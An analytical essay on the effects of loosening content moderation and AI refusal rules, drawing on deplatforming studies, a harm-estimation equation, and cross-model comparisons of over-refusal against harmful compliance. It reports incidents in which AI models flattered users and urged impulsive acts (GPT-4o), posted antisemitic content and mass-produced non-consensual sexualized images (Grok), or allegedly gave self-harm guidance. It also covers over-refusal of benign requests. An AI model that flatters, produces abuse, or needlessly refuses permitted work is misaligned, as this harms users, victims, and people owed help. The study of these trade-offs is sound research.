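Two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter banned Donald Trump and about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, followed a panel of more than 500,000 active users and concluded that the bans reduced the circulation of misinformation. The number of people in the panel sharing material from QAnon, a conspiracy theory movement, fell from about 650 to about 200 in two weeks. Users who had followed the banned accounts also shared less misinformation. It is hard to say how much of this the bans caused, because the attack and the end of the election dispute could also have made people post less.

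In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) tried to separate the effects of the bans from those of the news by comparing Twitter users with similar Reddit accounts. They surveyed the Twitter users before and after the 2020 election and estimated each person's political lean from the news sites they linked to. Right after the bans, these users linked to more extreme sites, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*, then drifted back toward the center over the following year. The Reddit accounts showed neither change. By April 2022, conservative-leaning users were the only group significantly less likely to still be active on Twitter.

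Over a longer period, other changes can outweigh the effect of a restriction. Twitter started removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, and from March 2021 it banned accounts that kept posting them. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analyzed more than 400 million tweets from 2020 to 2022. The most prominent US vaccine skeptics produced a smaller share of tweets than earlier trends predicted. But under the ban policy, their tweets got 40% more retweets per follower than predicted. And across all the skeptical communities, the share of vaccine tweets rose from about 25% to about 60%.

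Governments were rolling out vaccines and then requiring them, which gave skeptics much more to talk about, so this result doesn't show that the removals backfired. Broniatowski and colleagues deliberately avoid causal language. The result does show that a platform can tighten its rules and end up with more of what it restricted. Similarly, harm could fall after a developer loosens a model's safety behaviors, even if the loosening itself caused some.

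### Total attention to banned influencers

A study of one platform can't show whether a banned person's audience has shrunk or moved elsewhere. In *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) therefore counted Google searches for each person and visits to their Wikipedia page. They studied 165 bans of 101 people between 2016 and 2021, and compared them with people who had not yet been banned.

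Attention jumped in the month of the ban and then declined. After a year it was 63% lower on Google than it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and 43% lower on Wikipedia (24% to 57%). The researchers think these are underestimates, because whatever got someone banned would also have drawn attention to them. That seems right for most cases, though someone can also lose their job and audience because of a scandal.

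A third of these bans were temporary, which makes them relevant to loosening because people got their accounts back. The attention they received should have recovered if it depended only on having an account, but the researchers found no significant difference between temporary and permanent bans. They suggest that people who had been banned once may have behaved more carefully afterwards. The estimate is very imprecise, however. On Google, attention after a temporary ban could have been anywhere from 45% lower to 135% higher than after a permanent one, so the study is only weak evidence that restoring an account fails to bring back its audience.

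### Where banned communities go

Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates, in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. Members of both forums moved to websites that the forums' leaders had set up. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it. The percentages in this table are relative to the daily average before the move.

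| Daily measure | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | down 78 (30%) | down 215 (150%) |
| Active users | down 4,774 (65%) | down 777 (116%) |
| Posts | down 14,416 (55%) | down 2,651 (73%) |
| Posts per active user | up 1.1 (31%) | up 7.4 (123%) |
| Toxic share of posts about favorite targets | up 0.9 percentage points (42%) | no significant change |

Some of the drops for r/Incels exceed 100% because the forum was growing quickly and the researchers measured each drop from the trend's level at the time of the ban.

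Posts per user rose because the people who followed their community to the new site had already been unusually active on Reddit. The rise is not evidence that the bans made committed users more active, since those who moved typically posted less afterward, about 40% less for r/The_Donald and 30% less for r/Incels. The most active quarter cut their posting to roughly a quarter of its earlier level.

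The rise in toxicity on r/The_Donald's new site is harder to dismiss. It applies to posts that mention the community's favorite targets, such as Democrats and leftists. If toxicity rose by the same proportion in all posts, the total number of toxic posts still fell by about a third, because there were far fewer posts. The toxic share declined slowly after the initial jump, but it hadn't returned to its earlier level when the data ended.

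Twitter's bans sent people to Gettr, a similar service launched in July 2021. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr. Of the others, 10% were active on Gettr and 69% on Twitter. In January 2022 the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr, criticized its policies and quit within ten days. Many users left too, but those whom Twitter had banned stayed.

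Banned users seem to have been on Gettr mainly because they couldn't be on Twitter, and many would probably have gone back if Twitter had let them. They might also have behaved worse on Twitter, since people with accounts on both services were more toxic there, especially when they commented on posts by political opponents, who were scarce on Gettr. But these were all verified users, who had more of an audience to regain than most people.

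An attempt to restrict Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organize harassment, failed. In late 2022, after members had targeted a Canadian transgender activist, a series of internet companies stopped serving the site, and it was offline for about a week in September and again in October. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked the effects using a complete record of the forum's public posts. Some activity moved to the messaging service Telegram, then returned once the forum was stable.

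Activity and traffic only partly recovered, settling at about half their earlier level. Around 87% of casual users had left, but half the core members remained. The publicity also attracted newcomers, who grew more toxic in their first few weeks. The data end in December 2022, about two months after the forum came back for good, so the missing users may have returned later. Still, this is one of the few cases in which researchers could watch a community after it became accessible again.

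Casual users also seem to account for much of the fall in attention to banned influencers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues contrast their results with earlier studies of Parler, a social network popular with the far right. When Amazon stopped hosting Parler, its users became more active on other fringe sites, so their overall activity stayed the same. The researchers conjecture that bans mostly reduce attention from people who come across an influencer by chance, and have less effect on followers who seek them out.

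If they are right, a platform that lifts a ban mainly restores chance exposure. Chat models create much less chance exposure, because people usually have to ask for an answer before they see it. People who already wanted a newly permitted answer are the most likely to use it, and some of them will have found another model that provides it, such as an altered copy of an open-weight model.

### Accounts that came back

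*I'll be back* (Kapoor, Jain and colleagues, 2021) is the only study here that directly follows restored accounts. The researchers started with 56,927 accounts that Twitter had suspended by June 29, 2019, after an election in India. By October 8, 1,626 were active again. The researchers could compare tweets from before and after suspension for 688 accounts, and used 870 never-suspended accounts as a control group.

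In one study, daily tweets per account fell by 54% after the accounts were restored, while tweets from the control group rose by 5.5%. The emotional tone of the tweets barely changed.

The 54% figure is probably too high. The "after" period begins on June 29, when all these accounts were still suspended, so it includes days on which their owners couldn't post. Over the whole six months, tweets from restored accounts fell by about 35%, partly for the same reason. Twitter's policy at the time said that most suspensions were for spam or fake accounts, and Twitter had suspended some accounts by mistake. These accounts are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a platform reinstates people it had banned for hate or harassment.

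### Which effects should run backwards

When a platform stops hiding something, views of it should recover almost automatically, as Meta found with violent content. The more effective the filter, the riskier it is to switch off, because views rise by a larger proportion. Undoing a 12% cut in views raises them by 14%, while undoing a 95% cut multiplies them by 20.

Reach should recover too, but more slowly and perhaps not completely. An account can pick up new followers as soon as a platform shows it to people again, but former followers may have lost interest, as the casual users of Kiwi Farms seem to have done. For a chat model, recovery would be delayed because people who stopped asking certain questions haven't noticed that the answers have changed.

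Norms could change faster or slower than they formed. Deletion on Facebook seems to have made people more careful, and that habit could last for a while if the company quietly stopped deleting. But deterrence depends on what people expect, and an announcement can change their expectations very quickly, as may have happened on X just before Musk took over. An announced loosening should therefore affect behavior sooner than an otherwise identical silent one.

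Communities that have moved are the least likely to go back to how they were. r/The_Donald's members already had their own website and moderators when Reddit banned the forum, so reversing the ban would not have closed the new site. More people would probably have used both. That could be worse than the original situation, because Russo and colleagues found that toxicity increased most among people who used both. Banned Twitter users had stronger reasons to return, because their opponents and most of their potential audience were still there. Chat model users don't have an audience to return to, so those who switched to a more permissive model will come back only if the original is better or cheaper.

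Studies of bans measure what happens to banned users and their followers, which leaves out some effects of loosening. They don't measure whether the targets of abuse post less or leave when a platform lets the abuse return. They also don't measure how many harmless posts or accounts a platform recovers by relaxing a rule, which is the main benefit a developer would hope for. Nearly all of them cover only online behavior. One exception, which Grüning and Katsaros cite, found that a German law requiring platforms to remove illegal posts was associated with fewer hate crimes as well as fewer hateful posts.

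Direct evidence on reversals is scarce, even for well-known events. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compiles data on 25 moderation decisions from 2015 to 2023 for comparison. The types of decision it describes are all restrictions: bans, quarantines and removals. X's reinstatement of banned accounts from late 2022 is the obvious case to study, but the influencer data end before it, and Hickey and colleagues measured hate speech across X as a whole. Twitter stopped enforcing its rules on medical misinformation on November 23, 2022, and Broniatowski and colleagues' data end 24 days later.

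A platform could fill much of this gap by switching an existing filter off for a random half of its users. Nextdoor's trials only switched filters on. An AI developer could run the same test on a single refusal rule. The results would be easier to interpret than a platform's because one user's conversations don't change what another user sees.

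## How fewer refusals turn into harm, and when they do not

Loosening a refusal rule does no harm by itself. Someone has to ask for something harmful, the model has to provide it, and the person has to do damage that they couldn't have done with help from somewhere else. Multiplying these steps together gives a rough estimate of the harm that a change adds in a given period:

Added harm = [N₁ × q₁ × p₁ − N₀ × q₀ × p₀] × (1 − s) × h

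N is the number of requests the model receives, q is the share of them that seek harmful output, and p, the rate of harmful compliance, is the share of those requests that the model carries out. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark values before and after the change. The share of people who would have got the same output elsewhere is s, and the average harm per completed request is h.

### A toy case

Suppose a model receives a billion requests a week, and 0.01% of them seek harmful output. The model complies with 2% of these before the developer loosens its safety behaviors and 10% afterwards. Suppose also that 80% of the people asking could have got the same output elsewhere. These numbers are invented for illustration.

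| Per week | Before | Looser rule, same demand | Looser rule, q doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Share carried out (p) | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful completions | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Increase | | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| Net increase if s is 80% | | 1,600 | 3,600 |

The effects of demand and permissiveness multiply. Doubling q under the old rule would have added 2,000 completions, and raising p alone adds 8,000. Doing both adds 18,000 rather than 10,000, because the model also completes five times as large a share of the new requests.

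However, some of the new demand may come from people who used to ask a different model. If all of it does, s is 100% for the people the change attracts, and the net increase goes back to 1,600. A forecast should therefore use a separate value of s for them.

Comparing the "before" and "after" values can also mislead when something else changes at the same time. If N had doubled because the model became more popular, the equation would again give 18,000 extra completions, but 2,000 of them would have happened even under the old rule. The figures for abusive comments on politicians' Facebook pages have the same problem, because total comments had also more than doubled. Isolating the effect of loosening requires setting the "before" values to what they would have been at the later date under the old rule.

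Using averages for s and h is riskier still, because the most dangerous requests are probably the hardest to satisfy elsewhere. Suppose that 7,900 of the 8,000 extra completions are minor, with h equal to 1 and s equal to 81%. The other 100 are each a hundred times as harmful, and nobody could have got them from another source. The average s is still 80%, and multiplying the averages gives a total harm of about 3,600. Calculating the harm for each group and adding the results gives about 11,500. Running the equation separately for each kind of request is therefore better.

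The hardest term to measure is s. Some evidence suggests that it is high for many requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 questions about protein design, two thirds of which involved dangerous pathogens or toxins. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, so a person whom one model refuses can often find another that answers. But s should count only people who would have got equally good help elsewhere, and a weaker model's answer may be less useful, so s is likely to be lowest for the most capable models.

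The equation also leaves out the benefit of loosening, which is that the model mistakenly refuses fewer harmless requests. If the same change reduced mistaken refusals by a tenth of a percentage point, the model would answer about a million more harmless requests a week, or 625 for each net harmful completion. That looks like an excellent trade if the harmful completions are insulting jokes, but a terrible one if even a few help someone commit a serious crime.

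### Why demand may rise

People may ask for more once they hear that a model has become more permissive, just as hate speech on X seems to have increased in anticipation of looser rules. Others may switch from a competitor. Loosening can also prolong conversations that a refusal would have ended, which is the only one of these effects that has been measured directly.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied how refusals affect what users do next, using public logs of conversations with 15 models. Chat models' outputs are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing what users do after each response gives an estimate of the refusal's effect. In seven of the 13 samples large enough for a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

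The size of the effect depended on who was using the model. A refusal by GPT-4o made general users 7.6 points less likely to continue the conversation, but the drop was only 2.9 points in a sample chosen to include more risky requests. A simple comparison of refused and answered conversations would have exaggerated the effect for several models, because people who make risky requests are less likely to continue even without a refusal. For Koala-13b, an older open model, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after Kireyev adjusted for the content of the request.

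These results suggest that loosening raises N, but they don't establish that it raises q. Kireyev counted any further message, harmful or not. The logs also come from research sites that attract enthusiasts and people testing the models, so the numbers may not apply to ordinary consumers.

In one sample of GPT-3.5-turbo users, people mostly responded to refusals by trying again. Of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal, 78% repeated the request or pushed it further. Users also commonly sent an empty message, which made the model generate a new reply, often with the content it had just refused to produce.

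For people like this, p understates the chance of eventually getting an answer. If attempts were independent, someone who tried five times would succeed about 10% of the time when p is 2%, and about 41% of the time when p is 10%. After loosening, they would also need fewer attempts, so the number of harmful requests could fall while the number of people who got harmful output rose. A developer can avoid this confusion by counting people as well as requests.

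### Adjusting the platform evidence

The equation also applies to a social media platform if N is the number of posts, q is the share that break the rules, and p is the share of those that the platform leaves up. Twitter was already leaving up about 80% of hateful tweets, so its p could rise by only a quarter, while p for a model that carries out 2% of harmful requests could rise fiftyfold. Percentage changes measured on platforms could therefore greatly understate the effect of a drastic loosening on a model's output, although the model starts from a much lower rate.

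Other differences change the forecast in both directions.

| Difference | Social platform | Chat model | Adjustment to a forecast based on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | Other users | The model | Raise it for output that takes skill to produce |
| Who sees the output | Often the public | Usually one person | Lower it for abuse of others, raise it for harm to the user |
| Spread between users | Built in | Only if the user shares the output | Lower it |
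| Speed of change | Gradual, as people post and norms shift | Immediate for every request once an update is live | Expect the first effects sooner |
| Outside access | Researchers can count public posts | The developer holds the logs | Widen the range and expect less recorded harm |

People can already insult politicians without a chat model, so allowing a model to write insults should add little harm. But a model that starts writing working malware or producing realistic fake photographs lets many people do something they couldn't do before.

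Privacy lowers h for most kinds of abuse, since an insult that only its author reads hurts nobody else. But it raises h when the user is the person at risk. If a model encourages someone in a crisis to hurt themselves, no other user can object or report it, whereas a public post might attract a worried reply.

Output shared outside a private chat is usually subject to a second set of rules. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies of 40 popular social media platforms. Just over two thirds explicitly described how they handle AI-generated material, most often by applying their existing rules to it or requiring labels. The rest relied on their general rules. So even if a developer starts allowing a new kind of image, platforms may still prohibit users from posting it.

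That second check should reduce the harm, but not by much where enforcement is weak. For example, Gao and colleagues cite an audit that found X's reporting system inadequate for sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent. The checks are also less independent when the model and the platform have the same owner, as with Grok and X.

Outside access greatly affects how much harm anyone can prove, though not how much occurs. Appel notes that Facebook and TikTok let approved researchers request data through channels she considers helpful but imperfect. Her proposals for AI companies include legal protection for outside testers, and she mentions that users could donate their own conversations. Outsiders can estimate p in the equation by sending test prompts to a model, but they can't estimate N or q for a commercial product without the developer's help, so even a perfect test of a loosened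 model would leave the total harm unknown.

### Mistaken refusals and harmful compliance across models

Loosening would not make a model less safe if a developer could remove only the mistaken refusals. The most direct support for this possibility comes from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts. Other models classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Across the 21 models, mistaken refusals and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). If models could reduce one error only by making more of the other, r would be strongly negative.

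Some models rarely refused harmless requests and also rarely complied with harmful ones. On one set of prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused even fewer harmless requests, 0.26%, but complied with almost 30% of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones.

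The near-zero correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Recalculating r from the rates for this set of prompts in the paper's appendix gives almost the same result as the published figure, but leaving out Airavata changes r to about −0.38. That would be a moderate trade-off, although with so few models it could still be chance.

Two other studies found a much stronger link. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) created the prompts behind the figures above by having a model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that looked suspicious. They also kept a set of harmful requests. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful requests also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested 24 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on freshly generated prompts and also reported a strong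 link between safety and mistaken refusals.

The choice of prompts and models probably explains much of the disagreement. Cui and colleagues measured mistaken refusals on about 1,000 especially difficult prompts, each of which several leading models had refused. Such prompts separate cautious models from permissive ones. Al Hasan and Biswas used a broader set and included more small regional models, some of which are poor at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones. A rank correlation is also less sensitive to one extreme model.

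A correlation across models, whether zero or 0.89, cannot show what happens when a developer changes one of them. Suppose a poorly trained model refuses 20% of harmless requests and complies with 10% of harmful ones, and loosening it changes those figures to 10% and 20%. A well-trained model starts at 2% and 1%, and loosening it changes those to 1% and 2%. Harmful compliance doubles in both cases. But the poorly trained model makes more of both errors at either setting, so a comparison between the two would suggest that fewer mistaken refusals go with less harm. A group of models that differ in both skill and caution can easily produce a correlation near zero, even if loosening any one of them would reduce mistaken refusals and increase harmful compliance.

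### What happens when one model changes

Research on a model's internal representations suggests that how developers loosen it matters. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that mistaken and correct refusals are partly separate within a Llama model, so reducing refusals indiscriminately weakens the correct ones more. A more targeted change did less damage.

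Successive versions of commercial and open models give a more practical comparison, though they usually differ in many ways besides their refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas tested several generations of Llama and Qwen. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 prompts to two generations of four model families and had people rate the answers for harm. Professional testers had written the prompts to get around the models' safeguards.

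| Versions compared | Refusals | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | Mistaken refusals fell from 11.1% to 3.7% | 0.30% to 0.46% |
| Qwen-2-7B to Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistaken refusals fell from 2.9% to 0.8% | 0.33% to 0.16% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Fewer outright refusals of the testers' prompts | 19% to 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | Fewer outright refusals of the testers' prompts | 9% to 19% |

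Meta cut Llama's mistaken refusals by two thirds, while the model complied with about one more harmful prompt out of roughly 600, well within the margin of error. Alibaba's Qwen improved on both measures. These are the best examples here of a large fall in mistaken refusals without a matching rise in harmful answers.

In Ford and colleagues' tests, newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than older ones and were more likely to give harmful answers. The size of the increase is uncertain for both, because some of the paper's figures conflict and a different group of people rated each generation. The newer version of Mistral's Pixtral also refused slightly less often, but it gave fewer harmful answers. Ford and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, so their results can't show whether users benefited from the drop in GPT and Claude refusals.

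The difficulty of the prompts may explain why Llama and Qwen look so much better. The harmful requests in Cui and colleagues' set are fairly plain, and many models now refuse nearly all of them, while Ford and colleagues' testers were trying to get past the refusals. Deniz and colleagues found a similar gap between old and new tests of Google's Gemma 3 models. The safety scores of the smallest and largest versions differed by 1.1 percentage points on established tests and by 8.3 points on new adversarial prompts, where the largest version did worse. A developer that checks a loosened model only against familiar public tests could easily conclude that p hasn't changed when it has.

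The choice of judge also affects measurements of harm much more than measurements of refusals. The two judge models that Al Hasan and Biswas used agreed almost perfectly about mistaken refusals (r = 0.99) but poorly about harmful compliance (r = 0.356). On a set of prompts about minority groups, one judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% and the other 1.12%. They disagreed mainly about answers that included a disclaimer or gave only partial help. Developers can therefore measure the benefit of loosening much more reliably than the harm, and they should at least use the same judge before and after a change.

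Tightening a model's safety behaviors can also fail to make it safer. Weidener and colleagues scored models on how well they separated risky biology questions from benign ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions because it refused more benign questions without getting better at catching risky ones. Undoing a change like that should reduce mistaken refusals with little loss of safety. Grok 4.20 scored highest, although six models refused more often. However, refusing a risky question isn't always correct, since legitimate researchers also study toxins and pathogens.

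### Refusals in deployed models over time

A refusal rate can fall without the developer relaxing a safety rule. In Dai and colleagues' Wikipedia test, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of passages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. But GPT-4.1 cited the passage's length as a reason in almost 70% of its refusals, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, the rates are roughly 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. These figures are approximate because a model could give several reasons for one refusal, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Still, most of the apparent loosening seems to come from GPT-5 being more willing to repeat long texts.

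GPT-5 also offered summaries or versions with sensitive parts removed, sometimes without making clear that it was refusing. Dai and colleagues left these responses out of the refusal rate. A model can therefore appear looser because it offers partial answers instead of refusing outright, and its lower refusal rate will overstate both the benefit to users and any added risk.

Refusals also vary by chance. GPT-4.1 refused some passages on one date and repeated them on another. It repeated an article on anti-abortion movements in the regular tests, but refused in 75 of 100 further attempts by Dai and colleagues. Detecting a modest change in refusals on one topic would require many repetitions, and a single pass through all the articles with GPT-5 cost between $150 and $210.

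Results can also depend on how people reach the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which models had to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times through its website but never through the API, the channel that other companies' software uses. GPT-5.1 sometimes refused through the API. Both models' refusals had disappeared by the next versions tested, and a researcher who monitored only the API would have missed the change on Claude's website.

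Newer models aren't always more permissive. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested whether models refuse harmless tasks when told to answer as a person from a particular social group. Newer Llama and Qwen models made fewer mistaken refusals, but Google's Gemma 2 made many more than its predecessor, so forecasters can't assume a steady trend across releases. None of these tracking studies measured whether anyone came to harm.

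### Loosenings with little recorded harm

In February 2025, OpenAI removed many of the orange warnings that ChatGPT displayed when a message might break its rules. The next month, it released a new image generator with looser rules that allowed pictures of public figures and, in some educational contexts, hateful symbols. Neither change became as notorious as xAI's changes to Grok, so both plausibly did little harm.

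The equation gives some reason to expect this from removing the warnings. A warning is separate from the answer, so removing it may not change p. It could still raise N or q if the warnings had discouraged people from asking, but that effect is weaker than making the model answer more harmful requests. The image rules are different because they let the model make images it used to refuse. The model was probably wrong to refuse many of them, such as a mild caricature of a president. Others could deceive people, and p for those matters much more than the average for all images.

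A lack of scandal is weak evidence that loosening did no harm. In the toy case, loosening adds 1,600 harmful completions a week. If one in 10,000 of these leads to a public report, the first four weeks would produce 0.64 reports on average, with about a 53% chance of none. Even after three months, the chance of no reports is about 12%. Reports are less likely when conversations are private, and outsiders are unlikely to connect an incident to a change the developer never announced.

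Selective coverage can also make loosening look worse than it is. If developers make 20 changes, four of which do serious harm, and journalists cover those four but only two of the others, then two thirds of the known changes will be harmful, compared with one fifth of all the changes. A change that fixes thousands of mistaken refusals gives people little to write about, because the users who benefit may never know that the model would once have refused them. Meta's reported fall in enforcement mistakes is an exception, because the company had a reason to publicize it.

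These two biases work in opposite directions, and researchers can't reliably tell from a list of incidents which is larger. They would do better to start from a list of changes. They could take every difference between dated versions of a behavior specification, add the unannounced shifts found through repeated testing, and look equally hard for harm after each one. Developers could do this much more accurately by sampling their own logs, including conversations that nobody complained about.

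## How soon harm appears after a model is loosened

After a developer loosens a model, harm takes some time to occur, outsiders take longer to hear about it, and the developer often takes longer still to act. In the four best-dated cases, the whole process took from 16 hours to well over a year. Not all of these cases began with a deliberate loosening. OpenAI never intended GPT-4o to flatter people, and xAI says a mistake led to Grok's antisemitic posts. In the slowest case, nobody has established that the change caused the harm.

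| Case | Change | First harm | First public report | Developer's first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | July 7, 2025, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | July 8 | July 8 | July 8, about 3 p.m.: disabled Grok's replies |
| GPT-4o's flattery | April 24–25, 2025 | No known date | By April 27, in user feedback | Late on April 27: edited the system prompt |
| Grok's image editing | December 29, 2025 | By December 31 | By January 5, 2026 | January 8: limited image creation to paying users |
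| ChatGPT's self-harm guidance | May 8, 2024, and February 12, 2025 | April 11, 2025 (alleged) | August 26, 2025 | August 26: promised better safeguards |

### Hours: Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok replies publicly to X users who tag it. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice a difference, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. That weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. On July 8, Grok repeated antisemitic memes, expressed support for Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

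xAI blamed a different set of instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had unexpectedly brought back some old ones. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled Grok's replies the next afternoon. One of the old instructions made Grok mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. xAI said that the underlying language model was not at fault. It removed the old code and began publishing the new system prompt.

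If xAI's account is right, the episode was an accident, although someone at the company must once have written those instructions on purpose. Critics pointed instead to the line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had added deliberately. The historian Angus Johnston also objected that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself, since nobody in the thread had posted anything bigoted for it to mirror.

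Musk's explanations don't fit xAI's account very well either. On July 9, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On July 12, the day xAI apologized, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

These explanations could all be partly true. An instruction to mirror other people's tone will do more damage if the model has learned from a lot of hateful text, and a line encouraging politically incorrect claims could add to the damage. But in that case xAI was wrong to say the underlying model played no part. The timing can't show how much each factor contributed, because both sets of instructions took effect within about two days of the posts. xAI could test the explanations by running the same conversations with each set of instructions separately.

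The delay was at most 16 hours if the old instructions were responsible, and about two days if the deliberate change was. Either way, xAI had very little time to notice a problem before Grok was posting in public, so the disagreement over the cause has limited bearing on a forecast.

### Three days: GPT-4o's flattery

According to OpenAI, its April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company finished the release on Friday, April 25, watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28.

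OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier, but its launch tests did not check for flattery. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had also combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including using people's ratings, improving the use of memory and adding fresher data. It later suspected that these changes had caused the problem together. A developer that relaxes several rules at once runs a similar risk if it tests each change only separately.

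OpenAI took three days to notice and respond to the behavior, but its account doesn't say how many people were worse off, so the three days don't show how soon anyone was harmed. If the model encouraged someone to quit a job or end a relationship, the consequences might not appear for weeks, and they would have little reason to blame a software update. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

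OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, and to add tests for flattery. If these changes work, they should catch some problems before any user sees them, though OpenAI conceded that they can't catch every one.

### Ten days: Grok's image editing

Grok's second crisis began with a new feature that, according to The Independent, let X users have Grok alter photographs of real people from December 29, 2025, including by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. A user typed a short request, and Grok's account posted the result publicly. This is a borderline example of loosening, because the change was a new tool with weak limits, and it isn't clear which of these requests Grok would have refused a week earlier.

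Interest surged two days later, on December 31, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). That day, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

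That is a fourteenfold increase, and the feature alone probably doesn't explain it, because it was already available on December 29 and 30, two of the earlier nine days. Even if Grok had made all 311,762 of the earlier images on those two days, it would have averaged about 156,000 a day, less than a third of the later average of 490,000. Either the feature reached users gradually or Musk's pictures attracted many people to it. A chat model's owner can apparently increase demand for a newly permitted use just by demonstrating it.

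Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualized.

| | *New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | 11 days from December 29 |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 from January 1–7 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share sexualized | At least 41% | 65% |
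| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The size of CCDH's sample explains little of the 1.2 million difference. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's count of 12,995 sexualized images out of 20,000. For a random sample that large, sampling error should be less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 images in the total. The longer period also explains little, since it added only about 200,000 images of any kind.

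The CCDH and *Times* estimates differ mostly because of whom they counted. The Independent reports that CCDH's total includes almost two million images of women, which is close to the *Times* estimate. Most of the remaining million or so presumably showed men. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH also defined "sexualized" broadly, including anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The *Times* described its estimate as conservative. The two analyses agree quite well about women, but both used AI models to classify the images and could share some errors.

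Neither analysis measured consent, and CCDH's definition would also include a picture like the one Musk shared of himself. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, nevertheless calls all three million images non-consensual. The number of people whose photographs Grok sexualized against their will is unknown, though the accounts of women who complained show that it happened.

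CCDH's estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Scaling that up gives about 23,000 images, but sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Judging a person's age from an image adds some further error.

People outside xAI noticed the problem within a week of the feature's appearance. On January 5, the nonprofit AI Forensics published an analysis of 20,000 images posted between December 25 and January 1. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half showed people in minimal attire, mostly women. The same day, a woman publicly told Grok to delete a sexualized image of her that she had not permitted.

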